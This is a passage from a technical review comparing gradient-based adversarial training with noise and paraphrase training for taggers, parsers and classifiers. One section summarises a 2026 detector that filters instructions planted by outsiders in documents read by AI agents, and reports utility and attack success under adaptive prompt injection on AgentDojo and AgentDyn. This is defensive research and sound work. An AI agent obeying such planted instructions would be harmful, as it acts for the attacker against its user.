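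*Towards Robust and Generalizable Training* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) made the direct comparison for slot filling. Its data set, Noise-SF, has 861 clean requests about hotels, restaurants, trains and attractions, each with five noisy versions based on text from crowd workers. One version has typos, as in "loking for a musem to visit". Another imitates speech recognition errors, such as "four" for "for". The other three are a paraphrase, a version padded with extra words and a shortened version.

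The tagger was again an LSTM with a CRF, trained only on clean requests and artificially altered versions of them. The gradient method shifts the word embeddings using the values of the gradient, not its signs. The methods compared with it include random character changes, ordinary dropout on the embeddings, and erasing the whole embedding of randomly chosen words. The table shows F1 averaged over three seeds, with the three kinds of rewording combined in the last column.

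| Training | Clean | Typing errors | Speech errors | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.8 | 64.3 | 82.1 | 85.4 |
| Gradient step | 96.7 | 67.9 | 84.0 | 87.6 |
| Erased words | 96.5 | 70.9 | 84.7 | 87.3 |
| Dropout on embeddings | 96.0 | 66.4 | 82.4 | 86.6 |
| Altered characters | 96.0 | 76.3 | 84.1 | 86.4 |

Training with altered characters gained 12 points on typing errors, while the gradient step gained only 3.6. Erasing words at random gained almost twice as much as the gradient step. This fits the earlier argument that a misspelling can move a word's vector much further than ε. Typing errors changed 38.5% of the slot values in the test set, compared with 19.7% for paraphrases, so a tagger that relies on recognising the exact word "museum" performs badly. Unlike a small vector shift, erasing the word during training forces the tagger to use the rest of the sentence.

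The choice of method made little difference on speech errors, where all but dropout scored between 84.0 and 84.7.

A tagger with BERT in place of the ordinary embeddings gained less from the gradient step. On typing errors, the step raised F1 from 67.6 to 68.9, while altering characters raised it to 78.0. The step added 0.2 points on clean text and 0.1 on reworded requests. These small gains are relevant here because the step probably perturbs a hidden layer. Liu and colleagues treat the whole of BERT as the tagger's embedding layer and describe perturbing that layer's output. If the program follows the description, it perturbs BERT's contextual vectors, just below the LSTM. The experiment would then be the closest test of the method for tagging noisy text, though with a different kind of gradient step, and its results are not encouraging.

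The gradient step may be more useful as an addition to noise training than as a replacement for it. A second experiment used SNIPS, a collection of spoken requests, and added artificial noise to the test set. F1 fell from 93.9 on clean text to 71.2 on requests followed by irrelevant text. On the latter, altering characters in training raised F1 to 74.0, the gradient step raised it to 77.0, and both together raised it to 82.1. On typing errors, however, the combination scored 75.9, slightly below the 77.7 for altering characters alone.

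The combination also helped when a single request contained typing errors, replaced words and irrelevant text. F1 rose from 33.0 to 56.6, compared with 52.9 for the combination of altered characters and erased words. The improvement is large, but a tagger with an F1 of 56.6 is still hard to use.

Sajad U P's phishing classifier also gained far less from FGM than from training on misspelled text.

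### Rewording and substituted words

The gradient step works better on reworded text. In Liu and colleagues' slot-filling experiments, it scored higher across three kinds of rewording than altering characters, deleting random words (86.7) or substituting synonyms (86.3). On paraphrases alone, it raised F1 from 88.1 to 90.6, while altering characters lowered it slightly to 87.8. But across all three kinds, the gradient step led random word deletion by only 0.3 points, and the study gives no measure of variation between seeds. The benefit may therefore come from disturbing the embeddings in any direction, with the gradient's direction adding little or nothing.

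In *On Robustness of Neural Semantic Parsers*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2021) reached a less favourable conclusion about gradient methods. They tested three semantic parsers on questions about geography, flights and jobs. A semantic parser translates a question into a formal database query. Like a tagger, it has to interpret every important word, but it produces a new sequence instead of labelling the original one.

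They created the test questions by inserting, deleting or replacing minor words such as "in" and "the", replacing content words, changing the word order, or translating the question into another language and back. For the changes most likely to alter the meaning, they kept a question only if at least two of three crowd workers agreed that the meaning was the same. Of the questions with replaced content words, 83% passed, compared with 82% of the translated ones and 61% of the reordered ones.

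Some of the remaining changes are tiny. When "major" was changed to "main" in a question about rivers in Ohio, all three parsers left out the condition and produced a query for every river in the state. Changes to word order reduced accuracy more. On the geography questions that remained after reordering, the accuracy of one parser, Coarse2Fine, fell from 90.78% to 48.93%.

Huang and colleagues compared FGM and PGD on the word embeddings with adding altered questions to the training data. Adding altered questions improved all three of their robustness measures for Coarse2Fine on every data set, even though nobody had checked that the altered training questions kept their meaning. FGM and PGD hardly helped, except with accuracy on the altered job questions. The researchers conclude that shifts along the gradient don't capture changes of wording that preserve meaning.

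The comparison favours the altered training data, because the program used the same six operations to make both that data and the test questions. A parser trained on reordered questions could learn to expect reordering. Tagger developers seldom have this advantage. But the gain doesn't seem to come merely from having more training examples, because joining two random questions to make a new one, an older way of enlarging such data sets, produced no significant improvement.

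An embedding-level perturbation can't add or remove words, and a small one can't imitate a change of word order. Adversarial training should handle synonym replacements best, such as "main" for "major", but its figures cover all six operations together, so they don't show whether it did.

FGM had inconsistent effects on unaltered questions. It raised one parser's accuracy on flights from 73.88% to 81.00% and lowered another's from 86.16% to 79.81%. The test sets had between 140 and 448 questions, so part of the difference could be chance, but changes of six or seven points in opposite directions make it hard to recommend the same setting for every model.

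Gradient training can even make a model easier to fool, as the collapse in the toxicity classifiers showed.

### A sentence detector trained with FGSM

The closest recent experiment applies true FGSM to a hidden representation, but its model labels whole sentences. In *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) built a detector for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user and read web pages, messages and other documents in which an outsider may have planted instructions. The detector labels each sentence as malicious or benign, and the agent receives only the sentences labeled benign.

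A pretrained encoder turns the sentence into 1,024 numbers. It then encodes the user's request and the whole document twice, once with the sentence and once without it. The difference between the two results is another 1,024 numbers, which describe what the sentence adds to its surroundings. A small classifier with two hidden layers takes all 2,048 numbers as input. In the notation used for taggers, the encoder is E, the 2,048 numbers are h, and the classifier is U.

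E stays frozen, so only the classifier learns. Adversarial training starts from an already trained classifier and runs for three epochs. It perturbs only the malicious sentences, with one FGSM step from a random start, and trains the classifier to label the results malicious. The step size is 1.25ε, as Wong and colleagues recommend. Before training, the program fixes ε at 25% of the mean absolute value of the entries of h, separately for each half of the vector.

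The design avoids several problems described earlier, because the encoder is frozen, the classifier has nonlinear layers and dropout is off.

The total loss is α times the perturbed loss plus (1 − α) times the clean loss. In Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, α instead multiplies the clean loss.

For comparison, Liu and colleagues replaced the FGSM shifts with paraphrases. A language model rewrote the planted instructions in seven styles before training, and the encoder computed new vectors from the rewritten documents. Each paraphrase is real text, but unlike an FGSM shift, it isn't chosen to raise the classifier's loss.

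The hardest test used adaptive rewording, in which another program kept revising the planted instructions in response to the defended agent. The next table shows results on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in banking, workplace messaging and travel. Utility is the percentage of tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Attack success is the percentage of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. Rows with α above zero are averages over three training seeds.

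| α | FGSM, utility | FGSM, attack success | Paraphrases, utility | Paraphrases, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.6 | 8.0 | 57.6 | 8.0 |
| 0.001 | 58.3 | 7.6 | 58.8 | 8.1 |
| 0.005 | 57.7 | 6.6 | 57.1 | 6.6 |
| 0.01 | 49.4 | 4.2 | 50.5 | 3.8 |
| 0.05 | 44.0 | 2.1 | 41.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.1 | 44.0 | 1.9 | 24.6 | 0.0 |

The two kinds of training offer nearly the same trade-off between utility and security, though paraphrases usually keep somewhat more utility for a given level of security. At α = 0.01, paraphrase training does slightly better on both measures. Larger values of α are harder to compare directly, because the same α has a much stronger effect with paraphrases. Paraphrase training already stops every attack at α = 0.05, with a utility of 41.7%, while FGSM training never gets attack success below 1.5%. The agent completes far more tasks with FGSM training at α = 0.1, but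 this doesn't mean FGSM offers a better trade-off.

This is the best evidence that gradient-sign shifts of a hidden vector can prepare a model for real changes in wording, but it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the gradient. According to the training protocol, the perturbed loss covers only malicious sentences, so raising α also gives the malicious label more weight. The classifier may partly be learning to flag more sentences of every kind.

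One check suggests this isn't the whole explanation. Attack success stays between about 7% and 8% as the ordinary detector's probability threshold for flagging a sentence moves from 0.25 to 0.75, so changing the threshold within that range doesn't reproduce the effect. A better control would give the same extra weight to unperturbed or randomly shifted malicious sentences.

The averages also combine very different results. When α for FGSM training rose from 0.005 to 0.01, attack success in workplace messaging fell from 11.6% to 6.3%. In travel, utility fell from 51.7% to 26.7%, while attack success fell only from 3.6% to 3.3%. Liu and colleagues recommend choosing α separately for each use, which requires validation data similar to the text the tagger will process in that use.

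A tagger may not get the same benefit. The detector represents each sentence, whatever its length, as one vector of fixed size. Replacing, adding, deleting or reordering words therefore shifts that vector, and FGSM may approximate the shift. A tagger has a separate vector for each word, so shifting its vectors can't reproduce an edit that adds a word. It also has to find the boundaries of each name, whereas the detector makes one yes-or-no decision per sentence.

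Because E was frozen, the results also say nothing about how FGSM would change an encoder that can learn.

### New subjects and sources

Wang and colleagues report the only direct result on a new source for taggers with perturbed hidden layers, a gain of 0.34 points on WNUT-17. Rohanian and colleagues' perturbed network scored lower on patients from Bedfordshire, but this is little evidence about ordinary FGSM training because the perturbation depended on the predicted label.

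The sentence detector from Liu and colleagues was also tested on new subjects. A language model generated the detector's training documents from examples of banking, messaging and travel tasks. The AgentDyn test set adds longer tasks in software development, shopping and daily life. The table shows the detector's results on AgentDyn with FGSM training and adaptive rewording.

| α | Utility | Attack success |
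|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.7 | 8.6 |
| 0.001 | 27.3 | 10.7 |
| 0.01 | 24.7 | 6.9 |
| 0.05 | 7.0 | 2.9 |

At α = 0.01, utility is 12 points lower than in the top row, while attack success is less than two points lower. Most of that utility loss is already present at α = 0.001, where the perturbed examples have almost no weight. The top row shows the classifier before the three extra epochs, so those epochs or chance, rather than the perturbation, may explain most of the loss.

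The result could well be due to chance. Raising the ordinary detector's probability threshold for flagging a sentence from 0.5 to 0.75 makes it remove fewer sentences, which should interfere less with the agent, but average utility falls from 36.7% to 23.3%. Scores within each subject differ by multiples of five points, which suggests about twenty tasks per subject, so a few lucky completions could have inflated the top row.

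The row for α = 0.001 is a better baseline, because that classifier received nearly the same training as the ones below it. Compared with it, α = 0.01 lowers attack success by about a third and utility by less than three points. Paraphrase training at α = 0.01 is again slightly better, with 26.1% utility and 6.5% attack success. At α = 0.05, FGSM training leaves the agent almost useless on the new subjects, although it still completes 44% of its tasks on the familiar ones. An α chosen on familiar text could therefore be far too high for a new domain.

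*Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (Ming, Menke and colleagues, 2026) seems at first to show that adversarial training doesn't help when the subject matter changes. The researchers trained a model to recognise what kind of study a medical paper reports, such as a randomised trial, and wanted it to rely on words such as "randomized" rather than on the disease or drug. To test this, they replaced every medical term they could identify with another of the same type, so that a paper on bowel cancer might become one on bladder cancer. They then deleted, inserted or swapped random words.

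The "adversarial" part of their training is the gradient-reversal method that Liu and Lane used for slot filling, applied here to the paper's subject. The program does not perturb any vectors. Their other method, masking, replaces medical terms with markers such as "disorder" or "chemical" in half of the training papers. The table gives F1 over all labels and the percentage of correctly predicted labels that the model no longer predicted correctly after the changes.

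| Training | F1, original text | F1, altered text | Correct labels lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 57.3 | 25.41 |
| Gradient reversal | 67.1 | 57.6 | 25.31 |
| Masking | 66.8 | 60.1 | 20.55 |
| Both | 67.1 | 60.4 | 19.94 |

Gradient reversal alone saved almost no labels, and masking accounted for nearly all of the savings. Masking was also faster, with a training run taking about 11 hours, compared with about 20 for gradient reversal. These results support masking as a rival to FGSM, but they are not evidence against FGSM, which the study did not test.

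Ming and colleagues call the last column the attack success rate, although no attacker searches for damaging changes. The rate counts labels that disappear but not wrong labels that appear, so a model can improve its score by predicting more labels. Masking did make the model predict more labels. On the original papers, it raised recall from 65.8% to 68.0% and lowered precision from 67.7% to 65.6%. But masking also raised F1 on altered text by 2.8 points, which shows a real improvement.

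Too much masking can also hurt performance. When the program masked the terms in every training paper instead of half, F1 fell to 66.1 on original text and 59.1 on altered text. Some medical terms evidently help identify the kind of study. Excessive masking is even riskier for a name tagger, since the words to mask are often the names themselves. Masked adversarial training, described in the previous section, hides only one word in a small share of the sentences.

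### High token accuracy and missing spans

A tagger can get an excellent robustness score and still fail at its task. Sai Teja and colleagues' system for marking the AI-written words in a mixed text is an extreme case. Its test data include copies with misspellings, substituted or invisible characters, altered punctuation and swapped capitals. The best version, with two transformer encoders and a CRF, labelled 98.28% of tokens correctly but found only 45.75% of the AI-written passages.

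The standard for finding a passage was lenient. At the loosest setting, the words shared by the predicted and true passages only had to make up 30% of all the words covered by either passage. For example, if the true passage covers words 1 to 100 and the tagger marks words 51 to 150, they share 50 of 150 words, or 33%, which counts as a success.

A few wrong labels can still split a long passage into pieces too short to count as a detection. Suppose a 500-word text contains one AI-written passage of 100 words, and the tagger labels every word correctly except four evenly spaced words in that passage. These errors split the passage into five pieces of 19 or 20 words. No piece has an overlap with the true passage above 0.2, so the passage counts as missed under any score that requires more overlap, even though token accuracy is 99.2%.

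A CRF should discourage such isolated switches, because its transition scores can penalize every change of label. The passages the tagger misses may therefore be mostly short. Missing a ten-word passage in a 500-word text lowers token accuracy by only two percentage points.

Per-token precision, recall and F1 don't reveal the problem either. All three are also 98.28%, as happens when an evaluation pools the counts for both labels, because each wrong token is then a false alarm for one label and a miss for the other. The system did not train on perturbed hidden vectors, so its results can't show whether FGSM would help it find more of the passages. They do show that an experiment on FGSM should measure span F1 on both the clean and the shifted text. Correcting most of the remaining token errors would raise accuracy by less than two points, but it might recover many passages or hardly any.
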